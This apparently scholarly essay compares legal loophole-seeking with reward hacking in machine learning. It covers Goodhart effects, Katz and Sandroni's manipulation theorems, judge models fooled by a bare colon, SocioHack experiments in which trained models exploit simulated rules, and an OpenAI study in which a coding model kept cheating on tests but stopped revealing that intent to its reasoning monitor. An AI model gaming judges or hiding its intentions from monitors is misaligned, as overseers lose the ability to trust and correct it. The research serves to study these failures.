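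Levmore also argues that if hidden rules seem unattractive, adaptation may be "annoying but not terribly inefficient". The $3.2 billion is consistent with his view, since most of it moved from the treasury to investors and back. The waste consists of the fees, the litigation and the hours people spent designing the scheme.

### An optimum at which the goal is zero

"Goodhart Taxonomy" also gives a mathematical example of extremal Goodhart. Take two correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution, and suppose that only points inside a circle are feasible. In legal terms, M could be how favourably the law treats an arrangement and G how far the arrangement deserves it, both measured from their averages. The post gives no numbers, so let both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the limit be

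M² + G² ≤ 16.

Without the limit, the average value of G at a given M is 0.8M, which keeps rising as M increases. With the limit, G must lie between −√(16 − M²) and √(16 − M²), and this range shrinks to zero as M approaches 4.

| M | Largest feasible G | Average G without the limit | Average G with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
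| 3.5 | 1.94 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 0.89 | 3.12 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.20 | 0 |

Moderate selection works well. The average of G rises until M is about 2.9, then falls to exactly zero at the highest feasible M, which is no better than the average for a random arrangement. Near that maximum, the limit on what is possible determines G, and the correlation no longer matters. Heavy-tailed error, which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyses, is not the cause, because every quantity here is bounded.

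Only about one point in 200,000 has M above 3.5. A drafter who checked the definition against 1,000 known cases would almost certainly find a strong correlation and no sign of trouble. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point about AI systems, that a proxy may show no fault under weak optimization and then fail suddenly. A random search would also seldom reach the edge, but the designers of Son of BOSS could read the definition and build a transaction to fit it.

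"Embedded Agency" discusses a partial remedy called quantilization, in which a system chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a trusted set of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the expected error of the chosen option is at most c/f, so the guarantee gets weaker as the selection gets stricter. With c = 100, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected error to 1,000, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to 10,000. The method also requires a set of options that someone already trusts.

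Although a legislature cannot make taxpayers choose at random, it can limit a tax relief to transactions people carry out in the ordinary course of business. This keeps taxpayers' choices within the range of cases the drafters knew.

### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

A reward model learns to score answers from a finite set of examples, much as a drafter writes a definition from known cases. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in their best-of-n curves to answers unlike those in the training data. More recent work has tested such failures directly.

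*reWordBench* (Zhaofeng Wu, Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the wording or format of reward models' inputs in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some did worse than random guessing. These inputs were only slightly unusual, so a reward model can be reliable on a narrower range of inputs than its ordinary test scores suggest.

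*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yulai Zhao, Haolin Liu and colleagues, describes a more extreme example. The judges were language models that compared an answer with a reference solution to decide whether it was correct. They often accepted an "answer" that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings, which its judge marked as correct. Real attempts contain more than an opening phrase, so people who checked the judge on them could easily have missed the fault.

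Failures are rarer when a reward model only chooses among ordinary answers, as in the tests by Gui and colleagues. An ordinary language model seldom answers a mathematics problem with only a colon, but training can lead it to do so if the judge rewards that answer.

A court can ask what a definition is for, as the higher courts did in *Gregory*. Courts generally rejected Son of BOSS under the economic-substance doctrine, which Sancilio (2016) discusses together with the step-transaction doctrine. A fixed reward model's output is the score, and no second stage checks it against the definition's purpose. A developer can write the purpose into a language-model judge's instructions, but the judges that accepted a colon as an answer did so even though they had been given the question and the correct answer.

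A court's power to consult purpose has limits too. O'Scannlain followed the text because he found it clear, and the parties disagreed about the Act's purpose anyway. Choi (2023) argues that purpose sometimes cannot settle a question in tax law. When it can't, he recommends that agencies make explicit policy judgments if they are issuing guidance in advance, and that agencies and courts apply fixed rules of interpretation if they are deciding cases afterwards, so that taxpayers can plan legitimate transactions.

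Developers repair a judge model much as legislatures amend statutes. Zhao and colleagues added truncated answers to the training data and labelled them as wrong, which made the model much harder to fool. Like Britain's ban on naphyrone, this fix addresses a gap that someone had already found.

Extremal Goodhart describes cases at the edge of a legal definition well, and machine learning has a close counterpart. A bare colon and a Son of BOSS partnership both score well because the people who built the tests did not have such cases in mind. The law has one advantage, because a judge can sometimes refuse the benefit the first time a scheme reaches court, before anyone rewrites the rule. That advantage is unreliable, as the Rio case shows, because the court saw the gap but left it to Congress to close.

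## Avoidance with no close machine-learning counterpart

Gregory's six-day company and the Son of BOSS partnerships relied on a gap between a rule's purpose and its wording. Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that most loopholes have nothing to do with that gap. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), he compares legal rules to voting rules, and lawyers who exploit loopholes to parliamentarians who manipulate an agenda. If he is right, much avoidance involves no Goodhart effect, because a Goodhart effect requires a goal that the rule fails to serve.

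### Loopholes as killer amendments

A killer amendment is a change that legislators add to a bill to defeat it. Katz's Volokh Conspiracy blog post *The Real Reason for Loopholes* uses killer amendments to explain his theory. Suppose three legislators have these preferences.

| | Likes best | Likes next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Amended bill | Original bill | Status quo |
| Legislator 2 | Original bill | Status quo | Amended bill |
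| Legislator 3 | Status quo | Amended bill | Original bill |

Two of the three prefer the original bill to the status quo. But legislatures usually vote on amendments before the bill itself, so the amended bill defeats the original and then loses to the status quo. This is an example of Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each legislator ranks the options consistently. The amendment's sponsor has killed a bill that would otherwise have passed, without exploiting any mistake in the wording of the voting rules.

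The same thing can happen to one person who weighs several criteria, such as the price, safety and looks of a car, because each criterion can rank the options differently, as voters do. Katz thinks that virtually all laws weigh several criteria and so share this weakness. He sees nothing wrong with exploiting it, since none of the three outcomes reflects what the majority wants better than the others do.

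### The law as a choice function

Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, turn the comparison into a mathematical model. Let X be a finite set of options that a person might face. An issue is a non-empty subset B of X, containing the options available on a particular occasion. A legal system is a choice function L that selects from every issue B a non-empty set L(B) of legal options. The model specifies only what is legal in each situation and does not include proxies or purposes.

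In manipulation by contraction, someone makes an illegal option legal by removing other options, while leaving at least one option that was already legal. For example, a man under deadly attack can kill his attacker, die or escape.

| Options available | Legal options |
|---|---|
| Kill, die, escape | Die, escape |
| Kill, die | Kill, die |

If he arranges to have no escape route, he can legally kill. Letting himself be killed is legal whether or not he has one, so the law doesn't permit the killing merely because he would otherwise have no lawful option.

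Immigration law has the same structure. A visitor to the United States from a dictatorship may not stay if he could go home and live there quietly. If he publicly criticizes his government while abroad, he can no longer live quietly at home, and he may qualify for asylum.

In manipulation by expansion, someone makes an illegal option legal by adding another option that nobody takes. The clearest example comes from land law. Suppose a dishonest owner sells the same land three times. Adams buys it but forgets to record the purchase in the land register. Brown buys it knowing about Adams's purchase, and records the sale. Clark then buys it without checking the register or knowing about Adams's purchase, and also records the sale.

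- Adams has priority over Brown, because a buyer who knows of an earlier sale cannot defeat it by recording first.
- Brown has priority over Clark, because Brown bought and recorded earlier.
- Clark has priority over Adams, because Clark recorded and Adams did not.

Suppose a court that hears all three claims gives the land to Adams. Adams would lose to Clark alone, so he brings Brown into the case and wins. A different rule for three-way disputes would only give another claimant the same opportunity, since whoever wins against both rivals would lose to one of them alone.

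### Duress and the missing utility function

Economists usually use a utility function, which gives every option a number, to describe a consistent chooser. The chooser picks the available option with the highest number, and may pick either when two are tied. Katz and Sandroni use the defence of duress to show that the law doesn't work like this.

Criminals order an author to help them rob a bank. The law excuses him for helping if they threaten him with severe pain, but if they threaten to destroy his manuscript, he must sacrifice it rather than help. If he has to choose between suffering the pain and losing the manuscript, he may choose either, because the choice affects only him.

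| Options available | Legal options | What a utility function would need |
|---|---|---|
| Rob, suffer pain | Both | u(rob) = u(pain) |
| Suffer pain, lose manuscript | Both | u(pain) = u(manuscript) |
| Rob, lose manuscript | Lose manuscript | u(manuscript) > u(rob) |

The first two rows imply that u(rob) = u(manuscript), which contradicts the third, so no utility function fits.

The contradiction comes from two features that Katz and Sandroni expect of any reasonable legal system. Such a system lets people choose between harms to themselves, and it requires them to bear a small harm, but not a great one, to protect others. If the author faces all three options, the robbery is illegal because he could give up the manuscript. By putting the manuscript beyond his own reach, he makes the robbery legal, which is manipulation by contraction. A legislature could instead allow the robbery whenever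 all three options are available, but then someone choosing between robbery and the manuscript could make robbery legal by adding the threat of pain. The legislature can therefore choose which method of manipulation to leave open, but it cannot prevent both.

### Three results about manipulation

The Manipulation Theorem generalizes the example. A legal system is immune to both contraction and expansion if and only if some utility function fits it.

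In one half of the proof, the legal options are always the ones with the highest utility. Adding an option therefore cannot make a lower-ranked one legal, and neither can removing options as long as one of the top options remains.

For the other half, suppose that a legal system is immune, and rank x at least as high as y whenever x is legal in a choice between the two. To show that this ranking is not circular, suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, that y ranks at least as high as z, and that all three are available.

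1. If z is legal among the three, y must be legal too. Otherwise, removing x would make y legal, which is contraction.
2. If y is legal among the three, x must be legal too, for the same reason.
3. At least one option is legal, so x is legal whichever it is.
4. Then x must also be legal against z alone. Otherwise, adding y would make x legal, which is expansion.

So x ranks at least as high as z, and similar reasoning shows that in larger sets, too, the top-ranked options are the legal ones. The economist Amartya Sen had proved the equivalent result for choice in general in 1971.

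The Interaction Theorem concerns doctrines, such as self-defence or the rule about recording land. Katz and Sandroni assume that each doctrine covers only some issues and that a utility function fits it wherever it applies, so no doctrine can be manipulated on its own. They consider methods of combining doctrines that follow the doctrines whenever all those that apply agree. They prove that with at least three options and two doctrines, no such method can guarantee a legal system free from at least one kind of manipulation.

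To see why, suppose that a recording doctrine ranks x above y above z, and a good-faith doctrine ranks y above z above x.

| Options available | Doctrine that applies | Legal option |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | Recording | x |
| y, z | Recording | y |
| x, z | Good faith | z |
| x, y, z | Good faith | y |

Adding z to a choice between x and y makes y legal, and removing z from the full set makes x legal. One such pair of doctrines is enough to prove the theorem. The theorem means that no method of combining doctrines is safe for every possible set of them, but it does not establish that the doctrines of any particular country conflict. Katz and Sandroni rely on their examples for that claim.

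Lawmakers try to stop manipulation with anti-evasion rules. For instance, a rule could say that killing remains illegal if the killer earlier had a way to escape. He can get around this rule by going to a place without exits, so that he never has a way to escape. If the rule also covers the decision to go there, he can make his arrangements even earlier. Katz and Sandroni observe that debtors use this tactic when they hand assets to favoured creditors long before a bankruptcy.

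Their Anti-Evasion Proposition gives the condition for preventing this completely. A person now chooses a situation and then an option within it. The law is immune to evasion if and only if it is strict, which means that each option is either always legal or never legal. The proof is that if an option is legal in one situation and illegal in another, someone who can choose between the situations picks the one where it is legal.

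Strictness has a serious drawback. Suppose a robber threatens to reveal embarrassing secrets unless his victim opens a safe. The victim destroys the key, and the robber becomes violent. A strict law must either forbid the victim to kill the robber now, even to escape great harm, or have allowed him to do so earlier, when the only threat was embarrassment. Anti-evasion rules can still reduce manipulation, but they do so by making the law less sensitive to circumstances.

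### Why a fixed reward is immune

Definitions of reward hacking refer to a goal as well as a proxy. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses Joar Skalse and colleagues' definition, in which a proxy reward is hackable if a change in an agent's behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise compare the metric with the goal, G. Katz and Sandroni's legal system has no true reward to compare with, because no utility function ranks robbery, pain and the manuscript to match how the law treats them. On their account, contraction and expansion are therefore not Goodhart effects.

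A fixed scalar reward gives every outcome one number whatever the alternatives were, so it is a utility function. The Manipulation Theorem therefore implies that an agent can't manipulate it by contraction or expansion. Removing options never raises the best score the agent can get, and adding an option helps only if the agent takes it. The reward in *CoastRunners* was a poor one, but circling earned the same points whether or not the boat could still have finished the race, so making the finish line unreachable would not have improved the boat's score.

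This immunity disappears if the reward depends on which alternatives were available. Suppose a designer penalizes a robot for breaking a vase, but waives the penalty if the robot had no other path. The robot can block the other path and then break the vase without penalty, just as the man under attack can make sure he has no escape route. The designer could add an anti-evasion rule that penalizes the robot for blocking the path, and could apply it more thoroughly than a court could because the simulator records everything the robot has done.

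### Judges with cyclic preferences

When a developer uses a language model to compare answers, the comparisons may not fit any single score. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined whether these judges sometimes prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, and warned that such cases make model rankings unstable.

Judging by several criteria can produce cycles in preferences, as Katz's theory would suggest. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of criteria. The judge's preferences often contained cycles once it had enough answers to compare. Cycles became less common when it assessed each criterion separately, but they did not disappear, so combining criteria was only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues note that when every answer loses to some other answer, there is no well-defined best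 behaviour to train towards. They instead train a model to compare well with similar models on whichever criterion is its weakest. The judge preferred this model's answers to the original model's about three quarters of the time.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of cities, isotopes, jokes and people in the path of a runaway car. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases, no single ranking with random noise could explain the choices. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better.

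That is very close to Katz's picture of the law, but it is an interpretation, because Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist. Cycles also appeared in questions of fact. One model placed Denver third among American cities by population in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one. Population questions have correct answers, so cycles there are errors, and training a model to exploit them would produce an ordinary Goodhart effect. The questions about the runaway car come closer to Katz's theory because people disagree about the right ranking.

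Expansion has a more direct counterpart in a test by Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. They studied a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, such as the possible reasons for a bank customer's message. When they added an option, the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival typically shifted by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7. Even an irrelevant option that received almost no probability changed the odds. In the banking data, adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed the model's top choice in 15% of cases, compared with 5% to 6% for other additions. (Some changes would have occurred anyway, because the model's answers vary between identical requests.)

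Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the dependence almost completely but lowered the model's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. This result comes from one model on simple classification tasks, and nobody trained an agent to exploit the dependence. Katz and Sandroni describe a similar trade-off in law, where a rule that ignores the alternatives is harder to manipulate but gives worse answers.

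An agent would also need some control over what the judge compares. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an agent that wants B to win and can set the order can have A lose to C first. B then defeats C without facing A, and C has served as a killer amendment. Such control would be useful, because the choice of comparison can affect results. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied evaluations that compare every model with one fixed model, and found that the choice of fixed model often mattered as much as the choice of judge, or more.

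In ordinary training, the agent has no such control. In GRPO, a widely used method, a model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group, GRPO trains each answer to beat the others instead of raising the group's total reward. With some pairwise rewards and groups of more than two answers, there is no quantity that training steadily increases. This resembles a law without a utility function, but only partly, because the model writes the answers independently and none of them can add or remove a rival.

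A comparative judge can also fail in the ordinary way. In a preliminary experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) rewarded whichever of two solutions the judge preferred. The comparison was meant to make the judge harder to fool, but the model exploited this reward faster than the usual one because the judge favoured features other than correctness. Correctness was the goal throughout, so the failure need not have involved cycles.

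Cyclic rewards may become more common, because some researchers now build them deliberately. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic component to an ordinary reward model and reports that the combination does better on a standard test than a purely scalar model. However, there seems to be no published case of an agent that learned to add or remove options to exploit a judge's cycles.

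### Do these doctrines have purposes after all?

Supporters of the usual account can reply that self-defence has a goal, which is to let people save themselves when an attacker leaves them no choice. The lack of an escape route is a proxy for having no choice, and the proxy fails when the defender removed the route himself. On this view, contrived self-defence is a case of causal Goodhart, and Katz and Sandroni find no goal only because they left goals out of their model.

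They can also object to how the model describes options. Killing after an attacker has cornered you and killing after you have cornered yourself are arguably different acts. If the law treats them as different options, removing the escape route no longer makes an illegal option legal. But if the description of each option mentions everything else that was available, no option ever appears in two issues, and even an absurd law becomes immune to manipulation. Someone has to decide which differences count, which is hard to do without asking what the law is for.

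In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Katz offers counterexamples to the usual account. Devout people find ways around religious commandments, such as using a sale and repurchase instead of a loan where their religion forbids interest, though they surely don't believe God drafted the commandment badly. Katz also describes Poles in the early 1980s who protested by walking through town during the official news broadcast with their hats on backwards. The government was not bound by the rule of law, but it still didn't know how to stop them.

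The religious example is a difficulty for the usual account, though similar religious and legal loopholes could have different causes. The Polish example is a weaker objection, because even a dictatorship has to tell its police what to punish, and any list of forbidden protests will omit some that the regime would want to forbid.

Work that Katz himself co-wrote weakens the inference from cyclic choices to a law without a purpose. *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes* (Katz and Sandroni, 2017) is about cyclic choices by people who obey the law. For example, an author would rather rob than suffer pain, and would rather suffer pain than lose his manuscript, but to obey the law he must give up the manuscript rather than rob. In a later model by Feddersen, Sandroni and Katz, a fully rational lawmaker can deter some acts but not others, and the best law for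 that lawmaker can also lead people to make cyclic choices. People can therefore make cyclic choices even when the lawmaker has a perfectly coherent goal.

The usual account works best where a doctrine has one clear aim. A debtor who moves his savings into an expensive house just before bankruptcy, because creditors can't take a house, defeats the purpose of the exemption, which is to leave people with necessities. The account works less well for a visitor who criticizes his government in order to claim asylum. His criticism puts him in real danger, and asylum exists to protect people in danger. Legislatures may require that the danger arose before he arrived or that his convictions are sincere, but Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a blog that explains Katz's theory, notes that people often find ways around such conditions too.

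Circular priorities are the best example in support of Katz and Sandroni's theory. Rewarding prompt recording and punishing bad faith are both sensible aims, and each rule serves its aim in every two-way dispute. Neither aim determines who should win among Adams, Brown and Clark, so it is hard to say what purpose Adams defeats when he brings Brown into the case. In 2022, Katz and Sandroni presented their theory as a complement to the usual account. The evidence supports this position better than Katz's 2010 claim about most loopholes.

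### Income that neither country taxes

Some avoidance depends on institutions that a training setup normally lacks. In a hybrid mismatch, two countries classify the same payment differently, and a company benefits from the difference. The OECD addressed these arrangements in its 2015 report *Neutralising the Effects of Hybrid Mismatch Arrangements*, which covers Action 2 of its project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS).

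Suppose a subsidiary in a country with a 25% company tax pays 1,000,000 a year to its parent in a country with a 20% tax. Both countries let companies deduct interest but not dividends, and both tax interest received but exempt dividends from subsidiaries. The subsidiary makes the payment under a contract that has some features of a loan and some of a share.

| Subsidiary's country sees | Parent's country sees | Tax in subsidiary's country | Tax in parent's country | Total |
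|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Loan | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Shares | Shares | 250,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Loan | Shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares | Loan | 250,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 |

Companies look for the contract in the third row. Each country has applied its own rules correctly, and neither has obviously lost revenue that belonged to it. The subsidiary's country would have collected nothing if the contract had been an ordinary loan, and the parent's country would have collected nothing if it had been ordinary shares.

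There is still a gap between the rules and their purpose. The parent's country exempts dividends because it expects the subsidiary to have paid tax on its profits, and the subsidiary's country allows the deduction because it expects the lender to pay tax on the interest. Each classification is a proxy for what the other country does. The OECD recommends making each country's treatment depend on the other's. The subsidiary's country should refuse the deduction if the parent's country does not tax the payment. If the subsidiary's country allows the deduction anyway, the parent's country should tax the payment.

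To reproduce this, a training setup would need two graders that classify the same output independently, each designed to skip whatever the other is supposed to check. For example, a text filter might skip anything it classifies as computer code, while a code scanner skips anything it classifies as prose. A model rewarded for passing both could learn to write something that the filter classifies as code and the scanner classifies as prose. If one company runs both checks, it clearly wanted at least one of them to apply, and the failure is an ordinary Goodhart effect. A closer counterpart would need two owners with separate goals, neither of whom could change the other's grader.

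### Help from someone the law treats differently

A taxpayer can also pass income to someone with a lower tax rate. Katz and Sandroni point out that the taxpayer generally has to give away the asset, not just the income, because the law taxes whoever owns the asset. If a mother who pays 40% owns shares that yield 10,000 a year, the tax is 4,000. If she gives the shares to an adult daughter who pays 10%, the tax is 1,000, and the family keeps 3,000 more each year.

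The plan works only because mother and daughter are separate people in law but care about each other's money. The daughter owns the shares outright and could sell them and move abroad, so the mother has to trust her, where a stranger would want a contract. If the mother cares only about her own income, the gift leaves her worse off.

Many American states forbid a company to cover its officers' liability for certain breaches of duty but let it buy insurance that does. The premiums may cost the company about as much as covering the liability itself, and some companies have bought the insurance from their own subsidiaries. Scholars have suggested that insurers at least monitor the officers, but Katz and Sandroni doubt that the distinction serves any purpose. They suspect that it is a by-product of a legal system without a utility function.

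In a training setup, agents could gain by shifting work to a less-penalized agent only if they had different penalties for the same action, could hand work to each other, and shared an interest in the total reward. Suppose a developer penalizes a research agent heavily for each web search and a browsing agent lightly, and gives both a bonus for the finished report. The research agent would then gain by passing its searches to the browsing agent. If the penalties were equal, the transfer would not reduce the penalty, and without the bonus the browsing agent would have no reason to accept the work. Developers can build such systems, but a single agent with a single reward has no other agent to take its work.

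### Rules about motive

Like the American ban on structuring cash deposits, some wider anti-avoidance rules depend on a person's purpose. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies only if an arrangement is abusive and gaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of it. Two firms that move a factory in the same way may therefore be in different legal positions if one moves to be near its suppliers and the other mainly to save tax.

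People respond by changing the evidence about their motives. A company's directors might record commercial reasons in the minutes of a meeting, or delay a transaction until there is a real business reason for it. Delaying the transaction in this way is avoidance, though it would be evasion to invent a reason.

Liability for accidents can also depend on what someone was thinking, or failed to think. Katz and Sandroni imagine a manufacturer whose workers are statistically certain to cause some accidents through carelessness, and who is liable for those accidents. If he replaces the workers with the best available machine and the accident rate stays the same, he owes nothing, because the machine's accidents involve neither negligence nor a defective product. A reward function that counted accidents would give the workers and the machine the same score.

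To reproduce a motive test, a grader would have to reward the same action differently depending on the agent's reason for taking it. Developers can approximate this with models that write out their reasoning before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a coding model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on tests. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention.

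Motive tests therefore have a closer counterpart than hybrid mismatches or family gifts do. A model's written reasoning is like the minutes of a directors' meeting, in that someone can improve the record without changing the decision. The comparison is uncertain in one respect, because a court assumes that the directors had a real motive, which other evidence might reveal, whereas researchers don't yet know how far a model's written reasoning reflects what caused its action.

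### Machine-learning exploits with no legal counterpart

Some exploits exist only in machine learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects cases in which simulated creatures exploited errors in a physics program, for instance to gain energy from nowhere. A taxpayer can exploit a mistake in a statute, but she can't do what these creatures did, because the physical world has no programming errors.

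Imperceptible changes to an input have no legal counterpart either. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier became 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon. Small changes can matter in law, as when a French firm hires its fiftieth employee, but the rule specifies which change matters and a judge can see it. If a tax authority used an image classifier to inspect receipts, someone could fool it this way, but a judge who later looked at the receipt would still see what it was.

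## Experiments in which language models look for legal loopholes

Researchers can compare reward hacking with legal avoidance more directly by giving a language model some rules and seeing how it gets around them. The conclusions they can draw depend on the instructions. If they ask the model for loopholes, the ones it supplies show what it knows or can work out. If they instead reward it only for a good outcome, such as a cheap journey, and it starts to defeat the purpose of the rules, optimization has produced avoidance that nobody requested.

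### Training against simulated rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether training has this effect. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. The 32 historical systems use real rules that people exploited and institutions later amended, with the amendments removed. Another 20 are synthetic systems with planted loopholes. The remaining 20 retell the synthetic systems in fictional settings, such as a magical academy, with the same structure and scores.

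The model in training reads the rules, its role and a scoring table, and writes a plan in ordinary language. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. In a system about social media, for example, the scoring table gives one point per 1,000 views and subtracts 100 points if the platform suspends the account. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The model writes six plans.
2. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, matches each plan to a fixed list of actions, works out their consequences and adds up the points. The model in training never sees the list or the formulas behind the consequences.
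3. A plan that breaks a current patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how its score ranks in the group.
4. Training makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. For each successful exploit, the system writes a patch, which is a new rule that forbids it, and adds the patch to the next prompt.

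After ten rounds, Liu and colleagues compared the 60 plans with the amendments they had held back. A plan matches an amendment if it exploits the loophole that the amendment closes. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one plan matches, and precision is the share of plans that match an amendment. Liu and colleagues allowed three methods without training the same number of plans.

| Method | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
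|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Writing all the plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training did best on the historical rules, but the untrained model recovered more than half of the amendments. In a system with ten amendments, training's gain of 7.5 percentage points amounts to less than one extra amendment. Most of the avoidance therefore came from asking a capable model for a high score, and training added a little more.

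Training did not outperform the other methods on the planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that each of those systems has a single concentrated weakness, so the methods have less room to differ once they find it. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because training led only on real rules whose loopholes were already public, and the model may have read about them. In a system about drug patents, for example, its plans matched reforms from 2003 and 2013 in the right order and then matched proposals that Congress has not passed, but those proposals are also public.

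Memory cannot explain all of the results, since the untrained model recovered 60.6% of the amendments in the invented worlds. Training on the historical rules also helped with the planted loopholes. The best saved version of the historically trained model beat direct training on the planted systems by more than 15 points, although choosing the best version afterwards inflates the result.

Plans that match no amendment lower the precision, but Liu and colleagues also treat them as a sign of novelty. After removing near-duplicates, they found that 12.8% of the plans for the historical rules matched no amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes, and others may not work. A language model rated their feasibility, but no regulator or court has tested them.

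The researchers repeated the training with four other open-weight models, which recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one model. The results cover only the trained versions, so they don't establish how much of the behaviour the training caused.

### Penalties, patches and self-criticism

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring tables by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but had little effect on recall. This may be because the penalties apply to outcomes such as a suspended account, which a good loophole avoids. Similarly, a higher fine for breaking a tax rule does little to deter someone who keeps to the rule's wording.

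Changes to the training method did not help much either. In three high-stakes systems, recall was 0.70 without a defence. Making the model's writing less random reduced recall to 0.57, while a KL penalty left it between 0.67 and 0.73.

The model often refused when the researchers bluntly asked it to hack a system, but it almost never refused when they asked it to pursue a high score. When they asked it to review the loopholes that training had produced, it flagged only 37%. It was better at noticing exploits with explicit legal or ethical wording than those that relied on unclear procedures.

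The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five systems. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of distinct loopholes kept rising. Later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but were worded to fit the patches. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five systems, though six plans are too few to show that the patches had closed every gap.

### A language model as simulator and judge

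Gemini-3-flash ran the simulation and also decided which plans matched which amendments. Human reviewers agreed with its matching in 93 of 100 cases and accepted about 90% of its readings of the plans. Some of its mistakes made avoidance look more common than it was. In one case, a plan proposed removing pre-ticked consent boxes, as a ban on them required, but the model counted it as exploiting the loophole that the ban closed.

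The trained model might also have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. To check, Liu and colleagues showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. This is only weak reassurance, because training can push a model towards whatever scores well even if the model cannot predict the scores.

SocioHack is also poorly suited to detecting extremal Goodhart, because a plan earns points only through actions that the builders listed in advance. Any part of a new idea that they did not foresee earns nothing.

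### Ten types of loophole

To plan the synthetic systems, Liu and colleagues drew up ten types of loophole from earlier research. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant's paper but do not match the types to its four effects. The last column of the table below matches the types to the effects according to whether someone selects or intervenes, and where.

| Type | Example | Closest effect |
|---|---|---|
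| Accounting loophole | An agency splits its cases to raise its caseload | Causal: intermediary |
| State-transition exploit | A hospital judged on discharges sends patients home too soon, and they come back | Causal: cobra effect |
| Eligibility exploit | A start-up registers shell companies to claim an incentive several times | Causal: metric manipulation |
| Local reward loop | Police judged on the share of cases they solve favour simple ones | Regressional |
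| Rule inconsistency exploit | A financial firm operates through a lightly regulated country | Regressional, if the options are genuine |
| Ambiguity exploit | A seller ships empty parcels to create tracking records | None by definition, but the example is metric manipulation |
| Temporal exploit | A firm judged on quarterly earnings cuts long-term research | Causal: shared cause |
| Boundary case exploit | Someone inflates a reported figure to meet a limit exactly | Causal: metric manipulation |
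| Observation gap | A firm improves its compliance paperwork and nothing else | Causal: metric manipulation |
| Collusion exploit | Researchers agree to cite one another | Causal: metric manipulation |

Seven of the ten are causal, and none is defined by cases outside the rule-maker's experience. An ambiguous word does not always involve a Goodhart effect, as in the dispute over Marvel action figures. The inflated figure is evasion if it is false, and the empty parcels are at least close to evasion.

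The list classifies weaknesses in institutions, not how people exploit them, so one form of avoidance can appear under several headings. Splitting, for example, produces both the agency's extra cases and the start-up's shell companies. Another example, under local reward loops, is researchers who cut one study into several papers.

### Ten changes to airline-ticket rules

One historical system concerns airline tickets. The model plans for a traveller who earns points by reaching her destination as cheaply as possible. The airline's goal is presumably to charge as much as travellers will pay for the journey she actually takes, but its metric is the journey on her ticket.

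Liu and colleagues name ten amendments without explaining or sorting them. The descriptions below follow the usual meanings of the terms, and the last column gives the results of the sorting tests.

| Amendment | What it deals with | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-city ticketing | Booking past the real destination and leaving at a connection | Causal: metric manipulation |
| Restricted one-way pricing | Buying a return ticket for a one-way journey | Causal: metric manipulation |
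| Back-to-back ticketing | Overlapping return tickets that make short trips look longer | Causal: metric manipulation |
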